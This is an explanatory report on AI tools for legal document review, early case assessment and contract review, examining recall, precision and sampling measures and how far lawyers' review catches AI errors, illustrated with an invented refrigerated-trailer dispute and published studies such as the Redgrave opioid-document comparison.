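# AI tools for contract review, document disclosure and early case assessment, and how far lawyers' oversight limits their errors

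## How the tools work and where the lawyer decides

Artificial intelligence in legal practice mostly means software that searches, sorts, summarises and drafts documents for lawyers. In commercial work it has three main uses. In early case assessment, lawyers make a quick first study of a dispute's facts, documents, cost and exposure to decide whether and how to fight. In document review for disclosure, they sort a client's files to find what the client must hand to the other side. Americans call this stage of a lawsuit discovery, or eDiscovery when the material is electronic. In contract review, they check an agreement's terms against what the client wants. In all three, a lawyer normally makes the decision, or at least signs for it. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews, can change or must approve what the AI produces before it takes effect.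 How much protection this gives depends on what the person looks at and which errors can be seen in it.

Lawyers now commonly use AI. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's attorneys use it, up from 30% two years earlier, most commonly for legal research. According to Legal Newsline's *Survey*, the bar wrote to a random sample of 30,000 lawyers and 1,553 replied. The stated margin of error is two points, but only about 5% responded, and lawyers interested in AI may well have been more likely to do so. The Daily Record's *How are MD attorneys using AI in practices?* (2026) reports a second survey, of 1,302 people who graduated from American law schools in 2022, in which 48% called AI essential to their daily work and 22% did not use it at work. Both surveys count AI of any kind, including ChatGPT, so neither measures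 how many lawyers use it to sort documents or check contracts. Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026) says generative AI has moved from novelty to regular use in document review, but this is one litigation firm's impression.

### One dispute, three tasks

In an invented case, Brandt makes refrigerated trailers and in April sells forty of them to Norvale, a dairy company. In a hot July, the cooling fails on eleven of them. Norvale loses $6 million of stock and sues. The sales contract caps Brandt's liability at $1 million unless Brandt knew of a defect at the time of sale, so whether Norvale can recover more than that depends largely on what Brandt's engineers wrote to each other before the sale.

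The first stage is early case assessment, in which Brandt's lawyers need to work out within a couple of weeks whether to settle. They don't have time to read all 300,000 emails and files, so they use software to build a timeline, a list of key people and a small set of documents that damage Brandt's case. If the case goes on, Norvale will ask for every document about cooling failures. Documents that fall within the request are called responsive, and Brandt must produce them unless they are privileged. Privilege chiefly covers confidential communications with a lawyer and documents prepared for litigation. Meanwhile, Brandt is buying compressors from a new supplier, whose draft contract is ninety pages long. Brandt's legal department keeps a playbook, a written list of the terms it prefers, accepts and refuses. A contract-review tool compares the draft with the playbook and proposes redlines,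 which are changes shown as tracked edits.

In the example used below, an engineer wrote to a colleague in March, "the summer thing is back, same as last year." The email may be the most important document in the case, but it does not contain the words "cooling", "compressor", "defect" or "failure".

### What the software takes in and what it returns

Keyword search takes a list of words and returns every document that contains them. Lawyers use it to shrink a collection before anyone reads it. They presume that the documents without a match, including the engineer's email, are non-responsive. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) calls these documents the "null set".

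A trained classifier takes in examples. Reviewers label some documents responsive or not. The program breaks each document into features, such as words, phrases or fragments of words, and calculates how strongly each feature goes with a responsive label. Logistic regression, one of the two techniques that Grossman and Cormack rate most effective, then combines those weights into a probability for every unread document. What comes back is a ranking, without reasons. Lawyers call the use of software to classify or rank documents for disclosure technology-assisted review, or TAR. In active learning, a form of TAR, reviewers code the documents at the top of the ranking, the program retrains on their decisions and ranks the rest again, and the loop runs until the top of the list holds almost nothing responsive. If reviewers have already coded other messages about "the summer thing" as responsive,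 the March email should rise. (Grossman and Cormack own the trademark on one version, Continuous Active Learning, which is worth remembering whenever they compare methods.)

A language model can sort documents without a training set. In prompted review, lawyers write down what the case is about and what counts as responsive, much as they would brief a junior, and the model assesses each document against those instructions. Relativity, which makes eDiscovery software, sells one such tool, called aiR. Relativity's *aiR for Review* recommends first running the tool on documents that people have already coded, then changing the instructions if the results differ. According to Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results*, the tool gives each document a label, a score from 0 to 4, a written rationale, a counterargument and, for relevance, up to five quotations from the text.

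The tool normally provides no quotations for documents it marks as not relevant, so lawyers have less to go on when checking those than when checking documents it flags. Scores can also shift by one level between runs with identical instructions. This matters little at the top of the scale, but a shift between 1 (not relevant) and 2 (borderline) may determine whether anyone reads the document. Files with no extractable text, or too much of it, get an error code instead of a score, and someone has to handle them manually.

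Retrieval-augmented generation answers questions instead of sorting documents. If a lawyer types "When did Brandt's engineers first learn of compressor trouble?", the system searches the collection for passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them, usually with links to the passages. The model may misstate a passage or add something that no passage supports, which is called a hallucination. The search may also miss the March email, in which case the answer will be fluent and properly cited but give a date several months too late. Commercial legal research services work largely this way, and *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a finding that they gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Those tests are some years old, and current models may do better.

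Contract-review tools typically compare clauses with a playbook, whereas document-review tools compare documents with review instructions. They list the departures from the playbook and propose a redline for each.

### Counting the errors

Suppose Brandt's lawyers run a sorting tool on 1,000 documents. A senior lawyer who knows the case, called the subject-matter expert, then reads all 1,000, and the expert's decisions count as the correct answers.

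| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Tool discarded | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table, and Relativity's *Project Validation statistics* defines them in much the same way as the research literature does:

- Richness is the share of the collection that is responsive: 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10%.
- Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found: 80 ÷ 100 = 80%.
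- Precision is the share of the flagged documents that really are responsive: 80 ÷ 120 = 67%.
- Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are in fact responsive: 20 ÷ 880 = 2.3%.

Elusion is the easiest of these measures to misread. Here it is only 2.3%, even though the tool missed a fifth of the responsive documents, because the discard pile is large and most of it is not responsive. In a collection where only 1% of documents are responsive, a tool that discarded everything would have an elusion of 1% and a recall of zero.

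Most tools let the user set a cutoff score, and as Relativity's *Review validation statistics* notes, a lower cutoff generally raises recall and lowers precision. If Brandt's lawyers lower the cutoff until the tool flags 220 documents, of which 92 are responsive, recall rises to 92% and precision falls to 42%. They find twelve more responsive documents but have to read a hundred more documents in all. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on what those twelve documents contain.

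The 40 documents that the tool wrongly flagged are false alarms, and the 20 that it wrongly discarded are misses. A lawyer who reviews all the flagged documents sees every false alarm and can reject it, but no one sees the misses without checking the discarded documents.

So reviewers can believe a search has gone well when it has missed most of the relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident for material on 51 topics, refining their searches until they believed they had found at least 75% of what was relevant. On average, 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant (precision), but they found only 20% of the relevant documents (recall). They could not tell from the retrieved documents that they had missed the rest.

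The same split applies to the other two tasks. If the contract tool flags a harmless notice clause, Brandt's lawyer sees the redline and rejects it. If the tool misses a sentence on page 71 that lets the supplier raise prices at will, the lawyer has no redline to review. For AI-drafted documents, Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a missing authority or fact. A reader can check errors of commission against the record, but to find an omission, Williams argues, the lawyer has to redo the work that the tool was supposed to save. A hallucinated date in Brandt's timeline is therefore like a false alarm, at least in that the lawyer can see it on the page.

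Readers can miss an error even when it is on the page. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of the plain errors and about the same share of the omissions, which contradicts any simple claim that readers catch visible errors but miss omissions. The shares may be similar because a short reply to one patient gives the reader a fair idea of what it should contain. A lawyer gets much less of an idea from a ninety-page contract or 300,000 emails.

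Recall figures also depend on which lawyer decided what was relevant. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a review of 45,004 documents from the American opioid litigation. First-level reviewers, the contract lawyers who make the first decision on each document, had rejected 34% of the documents that the subject-matter expert called responsive. The expert rejected 61% of those that the first-level reviewers had called responsive. Neither was necessarily careless, since competent lawyers often disagree about relevance. The same review might therefore have 80% recall by one lawyer's judgments and 60% by another's.

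### Four positions for the lawyer

Writers on AI governance often classify oversight by how closely a person is involved in decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from a human on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Its sense of "in the loop" is narrower than the usual legal one. For legal work, it is more useful to classify oversight by what the lawyer reads, which gives roughly four categories.

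The most demanding approach is to read every output. If the tool labels 1,000 documents, a lawyer who reads them all can see both the 40 false alarms and the 20 misses. This approach saves the least work, and the opioid figures show that it still doesn't prevent every error, because a lawyer can read a responsive document and code it wrongly. When the output is a summary, a timeline or a set of redlines, a lawyer can read every sentence the tool wrote and still not learn of something it left out, such as the March email. Only a lawyer who goes back to the underlying documents, or reads the whole contract and not just the marked clauses, can notice what is missing.

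In traditional TAR, the lawyer reads only what the tool flags. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as software ranking documents for an attorney, who then judges each one. The lawyer sees all 40 false alarms and none of the 20 misses, and may add new misses by rejecting responsive documents. Grossman and Cormack estimate the recall of a whole process by multiplying the recall of its stages. If Brandt's reviewers wrongly rejected 34% of the responsive documents in the flagged pile, as the first-level reviewers did in the opioid collection, overall recall would be 80% × 66%, or about 53%. Brandt would hand over 53 of the 100 documents it owes, and its lawyers would have read 27 of the 47 missing ones. The software's statistics may not show the reviewers' mistakes. Relativity's recall formula leaves out documents that reviewers have already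 coded not relevant, and the company warns that its validation feature does not check for human error.

A lawyer can instead let the software's labels stand and check samples. LinkedIn did this in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust suit in California, and in June 2026 the court refused to order the company to disclose its error estimates. According to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), LinkedIn ran 25 search strings over its files, then ran the remaining documents through aiR without a training set. aiR's responsiveness labels were final, and people reviewed samples from each category. The population at issue was 204,444 documents.

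Sampling is the easiest way to learn that misses exist. It lets lawyers estimate how many there are, which they cannot do by reading the flagged pile, but it won't find most of them. If Brandt's lawyers draw 100 documents at random from the 880 in the discard pile, they should expect to find two or three of the 20 misses, and about 9% of the time they will find none. Finding two suggests that there are others, which the lawyers would still have to look for. The March email and a duplicate invoice also each count as one miss, however much they differ in importance. And a sample covers only the pile it comes from, so if search terms removed the email before the language model ran, no sample of the model's decisions can contain it.

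In the last position, the lawyer signs after reading nothing, or only a covering report. A partner who signs for Brandt's production this way sees neither the 40 false alarms nor the 20 misses. A signer can still notice an obvious error, such as a production of nine documents where thousands seemed likely, or a brief that relies on a case the signer knows and remembers differently. Under the New York court rules that Williams examines, anyone who signs an AI-assisted filing certifies that a careful review took place and is answerable for the contents. The signature is not evidence of whether that review could have caught the error.

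## Assessing a case early with AI summaries, timelines and estimates

Brandt's lawyers use AI first in early case assessment, when they know least about the dispute and are least able to notice the software's errors. They normally don't have to show the results to anyone outside the client, so no opponent will point out a bad summary before Brandt settles for too much or fights a case it should have settled.

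### Collecting and thinning the documents

The work starts with preservation. Brandt's lawyers tell employees to keep anything about the trailers, have the IT department switch off automatic deletion, and copy the files of the people most likely to matter. No later step can make up for a bad choice of whose files to copy. Freshfields' *The AI Blind Spot* (2026), a law firm's note on AI in disputes, warns that a tool may not account for deleted messages or conversations that moved to unmonitored platforms. If the engineers discussed the cooling problem on their own phones, the software will produce a timeline that looks complete but omits those messages.

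Next, the software calculates a digital fingerprint for each file and sets aside exact copies. The lawyers have to budget for the documents that remain. The software should still record everyone who held a copy. If the March email also reached the head of sales, that may matter a great deal in establishing what Brandt knew when it sold the trailers.

The lawyers then read a random sample to estimate richness, the share of documents that are relevant, which helps them budget for the review. They also have the software group the documents by topic so they can narrow the search. The software usually turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its wording or meaning, then groups documents with similar numbers. The lawyers can drop the canteen menus, for example, and start with the warranty claims. But a relevant email about "the summer thing" could easily end up among the holiday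 plans and be dropped with them. Reading a few documents from each group before dropping it is sensible, but it probably won't turn up one email among thousands.

### Richness and the review budget

Suppose the service department's files bring Brandt's collection to 500,000 documents. A senior lawyer reads 400 of them, chosen at random, and finds 20 responsive. The best estimate of richness is 5%, or 25,000 documents. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.1% to 7.6%, so the collection could plausibly hold between 15,000 and 38,000 responsive documents.

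The following cost estimate uses invented prices of $1.50 per document for a first-level reviewer and $5 for a senior lawyer's second reading of each responsive document. It assumes that the sorting tool performs as in the earlier 1,000-document example, finding 80% of the responsive documents and wrongly flagging about 4.4% of the non-responsive ones. It also assumes, optimistically, that the reviewers make no mistakes.

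| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents | 15,000 | 25,000 | 38,000 |
| Documents the tool flags | 33,600 | 41,100 | 50,900 |
| First reading | $50,000 | $62,000 | $76,000 |
| Second reading | $60,000 | $100,000 | $152,000 |
| Total | $110,000 | $162,000 | $228,000 |

The high budget is about twice the low one. Most of the difference comes from the second reading, because the number of false alarms hardly changes between the columns. A lawyer who tells the client only "$162,000" leaves out the range, which is the most useful part of the estimate.

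If the senior lawyer reads a larger sample of 1,600 documents and finds 80 responsive, the interval narrows to about 4.0% to 6.2% and the budget range to between $136,000 and $192,000. At $5 a document, the extra reading costs $6,000, which seems well worth it.

The interval covers only chance variation in which documents are sampled. It doesn't allow for a second lawyer disagreeing about which of the 400 documents are responsive, and the opioid review showed how large such disagreements can be. The lawyers should also draw the sample before search terms remove anything. In the vendor HaystackID's webcast *Make Your ECA Process Work for You*, a panellist noted that recall and precision figures typically cover the reviewed documents and not the full dataset. A sample of 400 has a 1 in 1,250 chance of including the March email, so the lawyers can use it to estimate roughly how much there is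 to read, but they can learn almost nothing from it about the most damaging document.

### Summaries, timelines and exposure

A language model can now summarise individual documents or whole groups of them, and lawyers use the summaries to decide what to investigate. To build a timeline, the model picks out events, gives each a date and a source, and puts them in order. It can also list the people involved and who wrote to whom, which helps the lawyers decide whom to interview and whose files to collect next.

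Dates are a weak point, partly because the time when someone created a file or sent a message often sits in metadata, which software stores separately from the visible text. According to *Document Content vs Metadata in eDiscovery AI* (Bales, 2025), many tools that claim to analyse metadata often work only from the extracted text. Even with its date attached, the March email is hard to place, because a model has to work out that "the summer thing" means cooling failures and that "last year" puts them well before the sale.

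The lawyers then match the evidence to the issues. In Brandt's case, the main issue is whether the company knew of a defect in April. This example assumes that Norvale will win something, and that Brandt will pay $6 million if Norvale proves knowledge and $1 million if it doesn't. With a 20% chance of proof, Brandt pays $2 million on average. With a 50% chance, it pays $3.5 million. Each increase of ten percentage points adds $500,000, over four times the gap between the highest and lowest review budgets. The March email could change the estimated chance by much more than ten points, so including it in the summary matters far more than getting the budget right.

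### Why a summary is harder to test than a label

Errors are harder to count in a summary than in a set of relevance labels, each of which is right or wrong, at least by one expert's judgment. A summary contains dozens of statements and leaves out thousands more, and two careful lawyers would write different summaries. To calculate recall, a tester would need to list everything the summary should have included, which is most of the work of writing one.

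At a mock hearing in 2026, Andrew Peck, the former judge whose *da Silva Moore* opinion gave judicial approval to technology-assisted review (TAR), ruled that a party could defend its use of Relativity's aiR by citing recall and precision. In *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, the legal technologist Neil Cameron objects that these figures show whether the right documents reached the production set, but not whether the summaries were faithful, the topic groups made sense, or the software's early choices about important witnesses were sound. He adds that the same prompt, submitted an hour later, can produce materially different results.

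Cameron's argument against the mock ruling is only partly convincing, because a lawyer can test aiR's responsiveness labels on a sample, however the model arrived at them. His argument is stronger for summaries and timelines, which have no label to test, but his remedy doesn't cover them. He would demand proof of TAR-level accuracy only where AI shapes what a party produces, and he leaves research and case strategy to lawyers' existing professional duties. Practitioners make much the same distinction, according to Morgan Lewis' *Ground Truth* (2026). The distinction has some logic, since a bad production harms an opponent who can't see the discarded documents, while a bad summary mostly harms the client who paid for it. But it also leaves the most interpretive use of AI with the least testing.

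Legal tools usually link to their sources as reassurance. A link shows that the tool found a document, but not that it interpreted it correctly. *Hallucination‐Free* (2025), a study of legal research tools, therefore counts a response as hallucinated if it falsely claims that a source supports a statement, even when the source is real.

In the *Pauliah* case, a declaration included pinpoint quotations and citations, but AI summarisation had made up some of the quotations. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* reports that the court ordered the attorney to pay $4,000 and the plaintiff $1,000.

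eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations are Different for eDiscovery Solutions. Here’s Why* (2026) argues that lawyers shouldn't carry their fear of invented court cases straight over to eDiscovery tools. That seems fair as far as it goes, because Brandt's lawyers already hold the documents and can open the one behind each sentence. But the links are no help with omissions.

### How well models summarise and order events

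Testers can get around part of the problem by breaking a good answer into separate facts and counting how many the model includes. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) did this for 100 American civil rights lawsuits, using a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and the settlement terms, to compare summaries by 12 models with those by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 66.6% for precision and 55.3% for recall, even though its instructions included the checklist. It almost always got the filing date right and did worst on settlements, which appear in few cases and usually near the end of the file. Its checklist score fell by about 10% between the shortest and longest cases.

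The test compares the model's summary with an expert's, so a true fact that the expert left out counts against the model's precision. The third of the model's facts that did not match were therefore not necessarily false. Some omissions may come from brevity, since on the longest cases the experts wrote about 1,200 words and most of the leading commercial models wrote only 500 to 800. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well omit less. Even so, the pattern is a problem for anyone relying on a summary to find one rare email.

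Lawyers omit things too. Vals AI, a testing company, compared commercial legal tools with lawyers in February 2025, using questions and model answers from law firms. The lawyers didn't know they were part of a test.

| | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Harvey | Oliver | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 50.3% | 77.2% | 72.1% | 62.4% | 58.9% |
| Chronologies | 80.2% | 78.0% | 80.2% | 66.9% | withdrew |

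Every tool beat the lawyers at summaries, and the best tool tied with them on chronologies. But another language model scored each answer by the share of expected points it contained, which tends to favour longer answers. Vendors could also withdraw from a task before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI. The results are good evidence that a tool can summarise a document it is given, but weaker evidence of how it would perform on 500,000 documents that nobody has read.

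For timelines, finding the events seems to be harder than ordering them. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Chinese court cases. Given four events from a case, GPT-5.4 put them in the right order 98% of the time. It was right about 85% of the time when it had to find the event nearest to a given one, or all the events between two others. Court judgments are fairly orderly accounts, unlike a company's emails, so models may do worse on the emails.

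A model can also make errors after it has the dates. Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026), in *Time as Structure*, asked models whether claims in British employment cases had met the filing deadline, a question that can settle a dispute at the outset. Three GPT models contradicted their own working in 6 of 21 responses, each time calling a late claim timely. The researchers also built a system in which a model extracts the dates and ordinary code does the arithmetic. On a larger set of altered cases, it was right 90% of the time where both methods gave an answer, against 61% for a model answering directly. But it gave no answer in a third of the cases, and when those were counted as errors it did slightly worse than the model (60% against 65%). A lawyer checking a deadline may still prefer a system that gives no answer when it can't determine one.

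None of these tests measures early case assessment as Brandt's lawyers would do it, from a raw collection of documents to a decision about settlement. No published independent test of a commercial tool appears to cover that whole task. Vendors still make large claims, and the panel in HaystackID's *From Hype to Workflow* argued that organisations with older discovery workflows should rethink them. Butler (2026) observes in *When tools aren't enough* that many lawyers rely on vendors to supply and interpret accuracy figures. Those lawyers may have no such figures for early case assessment.

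### When the first account steers the search

Suppose the AI timeline wrongly dates Brandt's first knowledge of cooling trouble to July. The lawyers interview the people who dealt with the July failures, limit their searches to documents from June onwards, and write review instructions that describe a sudden summer fault. Their date limit excludes the March email, so every document they find fits the timeline. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate or account. It is especially dangerous here because the early error leads the lawyers to exclude the evidence that would expose it.

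Freshfields also worries that the software itself may give too much weight to early patterns and fail to revisit them as new evidence arrives. The firm says a January 2026 study, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026), highlights "this exact problem", but the study doesn't quite show that.

Pulvino and colleagues took 20 real police reports of shoplifting and drug offences and wrote a second version of each with a legal flaw, such as an unconstitutional search or a negative drug test. They had a model write over 140,000 memos on whether to prosecute, each with a score, where anything above 50 favoured charges. Average scores stayed above 50 in virtually every condition unless the flaw was severe. With a detailed prompt from a defence lawyer, a severe flaw cut the score by about 35 points, while lesser flaws cut it by only 4 to 6. Memos written from detailed prompts often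 mentioned the legal problem but still recommended prosecution, so a mention of contrary evidence doesn't prove that the model weighed it.

But the researchers submitted every report in a new conversation, with the flaw already in it. The model never had to revise an earlier view, so the experiment measured an existing lean towards prosecution, not anchoring. In the defence prompts, the researchers also asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score there could be a reasonable forecast. The model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now very old, and Freshfields doesn't mention this. No lawyer read the memos as part of the experiment, so the claim that the memos would make prosecutors more likely to charge rests on earlier research on pilots and judges.

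*GAVEL* contains evidence closer to Freshfields' worry. In one method, a model read a case file in portions, updating a checklist as it went. This found many more of the relevant facts, but wrong entries from earlier portions tended to stay on the checklist. This is a small result from open-source models, but it is an example of software failing to correct an early mistake.

The argument that an early AI account can mislead a legal team therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how the search works, with little direct measurement, but the reasoning is strong enough to act on. Brandt's lawyers can write down what would prove the timeline wrong, such as any complaint made before April about cooling, and search for that before they narrow the dates. They should also read some documents from the months they plan to exclude.

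### Predicting the outcome

Some tools also estimate the chance of winning or the likely damages. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) explains why these predictions are so hard to evaluate. It cites a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, of which only 12 did. Most of the others gave the software text from the final judgment, which included the verdict. This problem, known as leakage, makes a model look far more accurate than it would be before trial. The models that did predict decisions were much less accurate.

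Better data would solve only part of this. The documents don't contain everything that affects a case, judges differ, the law changes, and any one jurisdiction supplies few examples. Most civil disputes never reach a verdict, often because they settle, so a model trained on judgments learns from the unusual cases that do. The result of one trial also can't show whether a tool was right to give Brandt a 35% chance of winning. A tester would need many forecasts of 35% to see whether clients won about 35% of those cases.

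A high overall accuracy rate can also mislead. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024), a large study of judges' decisions, notes that many jurists consider at least 90% of cases easy. A predictor could therefore be 90% accurate and still get every hard case wrong, and those are the cases clients mostly want predictions for.

Later researchers have taken more care over leakage, though it is difficult to remove completely. Zhyrko and colleagues used judgments issued after their models' training data ended and deleted every sentence that gave away the answer. The appellant's identity still hinted at the original verdict, because people appeal decisions they have lost. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell instead used language models to simulate jurors and compared them with human mock jurors. Some models refused to play the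 part and others produced implausible people, and the authors stress the method's limits.

Damages estimates seem to have had even less testing. For Brandt, a lawyer can at least check the arithmetic, since the contract sets the cap and Norvale's records should show the value of the lost stock. But the lawyer has no similar record for checking the chance that a court will find Brandt knew about the defect. If a tool estimates that chance, the lawyers should treat the estimate as one more opinion and ask which documents would change it.

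## Sorting documents for disclosure

If Brandt doesn't settle, Norvale will ask for every document about cooling failures, and Brandt's lawyers will have to decide which of several hundred thousand files are responsive to the request. They can train a classifier on reviewers' decisions (active learning) or give a language model written instructions (prompted review). In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of the two methods, in which the language model found far more of the responsive documents in far fewer hours. Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and concluded that the gap came largely from letting human reviewers reject documents in one process but not in the other.

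### Active learning

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, presented evidence that human assessors missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. This challenged lawyers' long-held view that reading every document was the safest way to review. A year later, Judge Peck relied on studies of this kind in *Da Silva Moore*, the first federal decision to approve technology-assisted review (TAR).

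In early TAR systems, senior lawyers coded a set of training documents, tested the model against a separate set and stopped training once its predictions matched their own well enough. The ranking then stayed fixed. In active learning, training continues for as long as the review does. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues describe current practice in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), and for Brandt it would go roughly like this:

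1. The lawyers give the software a starting point, such as a few warranty complaints they already know about. The version that Cormack and Grossman (2015) describe in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* can start from a short query or a single relevant document.
2. Reviewers read a first batch and code each document responsive or not.
3. The program retrains on all the decisions so far and re-ranks every unread document.
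4. Reviewers read the new top of the list, and the cycle repeats. Good systems also add some randomly chosen documents, because the reviewers' early decisions could otherwise steer the software away from a whole subject.
5. The lawyers stop when new batches contain hardly anything responsive. They record their reasons and read a random sample of the unread documents to estimate what they are leaving behind.

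The stopping rule can miss responsive documents. A run of poor batches shows that few remain near the top of the model's ranking, but there may be others further down. If Brandt's reviewers have coded hundreds of formal warranty claims and nothing like the engineer's March email, that email may stay near the bottom throughout the review. The program also learns from reviewers' mistakes. When a reviewer wrongly rejects one email about "the summer thing", it ranks similar emails lower.

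### Prompted review

In prompted review, the lawyers do most of their work before the software sorts the collection. Ahmadia and colleagues divide the process into three stages: developing the instructions, validating them on a random sample, and applying them to the whole collection.

Sexton's *Anatomy of a Gen AI Review* describes a real contract dispute, with some facts changed for confidentiality. Sexton works for JND eDiscovery, which ran the review with aiR, and Relativity published the account. The team used search terms and other restrictions to cut the collection from 821,523 documents to 197,010, and set aside another 4,932 that the tool couldn't process. They grouped the opponent's 46 requests into ten topics, each with its own prompt.

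The team then ran the prompts on small samples. An attorney read the results and explained each disagreement, and the team rewrote the prompts and ran them again. They did this 13 times, using 206 documents. Some samples were random, while others deliberately included odd or borderline documents that a small random sample would probably miss. Suppose Brandt's model marks a maintenance invoice responsive because it mentions a compressor, and its rationale quotes a line about an air compressor in the workshop. The lawyer can see what went wrong and add a sentence to the instructions.

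For validation, two attorneys coded a fresh random sample of 1,000 documents and compared their decisions with aiR's. If the lawyers use this sample to improve the prompts, they can't report the earlier test result, because changing the prompts creates a new classifier that needs a new test. Ahmadia and colleagues add that the person writing the prompts should not see the test documents.

The client shared the recall and precision estimates with the other side, ran the model on the full set and chose to include borderline documents, which gave 32,172 responsive documents. Attorneys spent 19.5 hours on the project, 14 of them on validation. In the steps Sexton describes, they read about 1,200 documents, or 0.6% of those the model sorted. The recall estimate does not cover the roughly 620,000 documents the team had removed before the model ran.

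The quotations and rationale given with each label help reveal misunderstandings, but Ahmadia and colleagues warn that a rationale may not reflect how the model reached its label, and that a persuasive one can make reviewers rely on it too much. They recommend sampling even when the rationales look sound.

### The Redgrave comparison

Robert Keeling and colleagues at Redgrave ran both methods on the 45,004 opioid documents described earlier, which come from a public archive. The test was difficult because a document counted as responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had obeyed, broken or recklessly ignored federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so a mention of opioid sales was not enough.

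In the active-learning review, 24 first-level reviewers worked with Relativity's older classifier. In the prompted review, one lawyer wrote instructions for aiR, and its labels were accepted without anyone reading the documents it flagged. A subject-matter expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's output and found 73 responsive. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

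| | aiR | Active learning with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of 1,000 | 224 | 120 |
| Expert agreed | 64 | 47 |
| Expert disagreed | 160 | 73 |
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Human hours, whole collection | 18 | 1,123 |

The recall figures are rough because the sample had only 73 responsive documents. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 78% to 94% for aiR and from 52% to 75% for the human process. They don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In the sample, aiR found 17 more responsive documents than the human process but also wrongly marked 87 more as responsive. It reached 88% recall only because Redgrave counted its borderline documents and processing errors as responsive.

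Keeling, in *Results Are In*, calls the difference in hours a 98% reduction. That is fair, but after those 18 hours nobody had read the documents aiR flagged, about 10,000 across the whole collection. The human team read roughly 30 to 40 documents an hour, so checking the flagged documents at that speed would take another 250 to 330 hours. That would still save around 70% of the human time.

### Why the human team's check reported 100%

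Before the expert's results came in, the human team tested its own work by sampling the documents it had set aside, the usual check for active learning, and estimated 100% recall. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, treats this as the study's most memorable finding, because the review had passed a test that courts accept despite missing more than a third of the responsive documents.

According to Cormack and Grossman's figures, the reviewers had seen and rejected most of the missing documents. The software gave them about 71 of the 73 documents the expert judged responsive, and they rejected 24. Only two were in the unread pile. The check sampled that pile and took the reviewers' decisions as correct, so it could not find the 24 rejected documents however large the sample was.

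The 100% figure was nearly right by the reviewers' own standard. They would have called about 124 of the 1,000 sampled documents responsive, and their process had found about 120 of those, or 97%. The check measured how well the software found documents that this team would accept, not whether the team agreed with the expert about what was responsive. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) reports a similar problem with another provider's tool, for which the same kind of check gave "inconsistent and improbably high recall estimates".

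In a better check, a senior lawyer would code a sample from the whole collection, including documents that reviewers had already rejected, without seeing how they had been coded before. Redgrave did this with its 1,000 documents.

### What happens when reviewers have the last word

Cormack and Grossman argue that Redgrave compared two different tasks. In the active-learning process, a document was produced only if the software surfaced it and a reviewer accepted it, while in the aiR process the software's label was enough. They recalculated recall for both tools with and without the reviewer's decision, still using the expert's decisions as the standard.

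| Recall | Reviewers can reject documents | Software has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 59.5% | 88% |
| Relativity active learning | 64% | 97.2% |

On these figures, aiR's advantage disappears. A reviewer who checks only flagged documents can only remove documents from the production, so this check can lower recall but can't raise it. Here, reviewers removed about a third of the responsive documents that each tool had found. Because the first-level reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert called responsive, no software could have raised recall above 66% while they made the final decision.

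Cormack and Grossman treat the right-hand column with too little caution. Relativity's active-learning tool had queued 34,409 documents for reading, 76% of the collection, and the 97.2% figure applies only if all of them go to the other side. Only about 9% of those would be responsive by the expert's standard. aiR reached 88% by flagging 22% of the collection, which is a much more useful result. Cormack and Grossman concede that producing everything in the active-learning queue would probably be disproportionate, but the headline comparison of 88% with 97.2% doesn't show how different the two sets of documents are.

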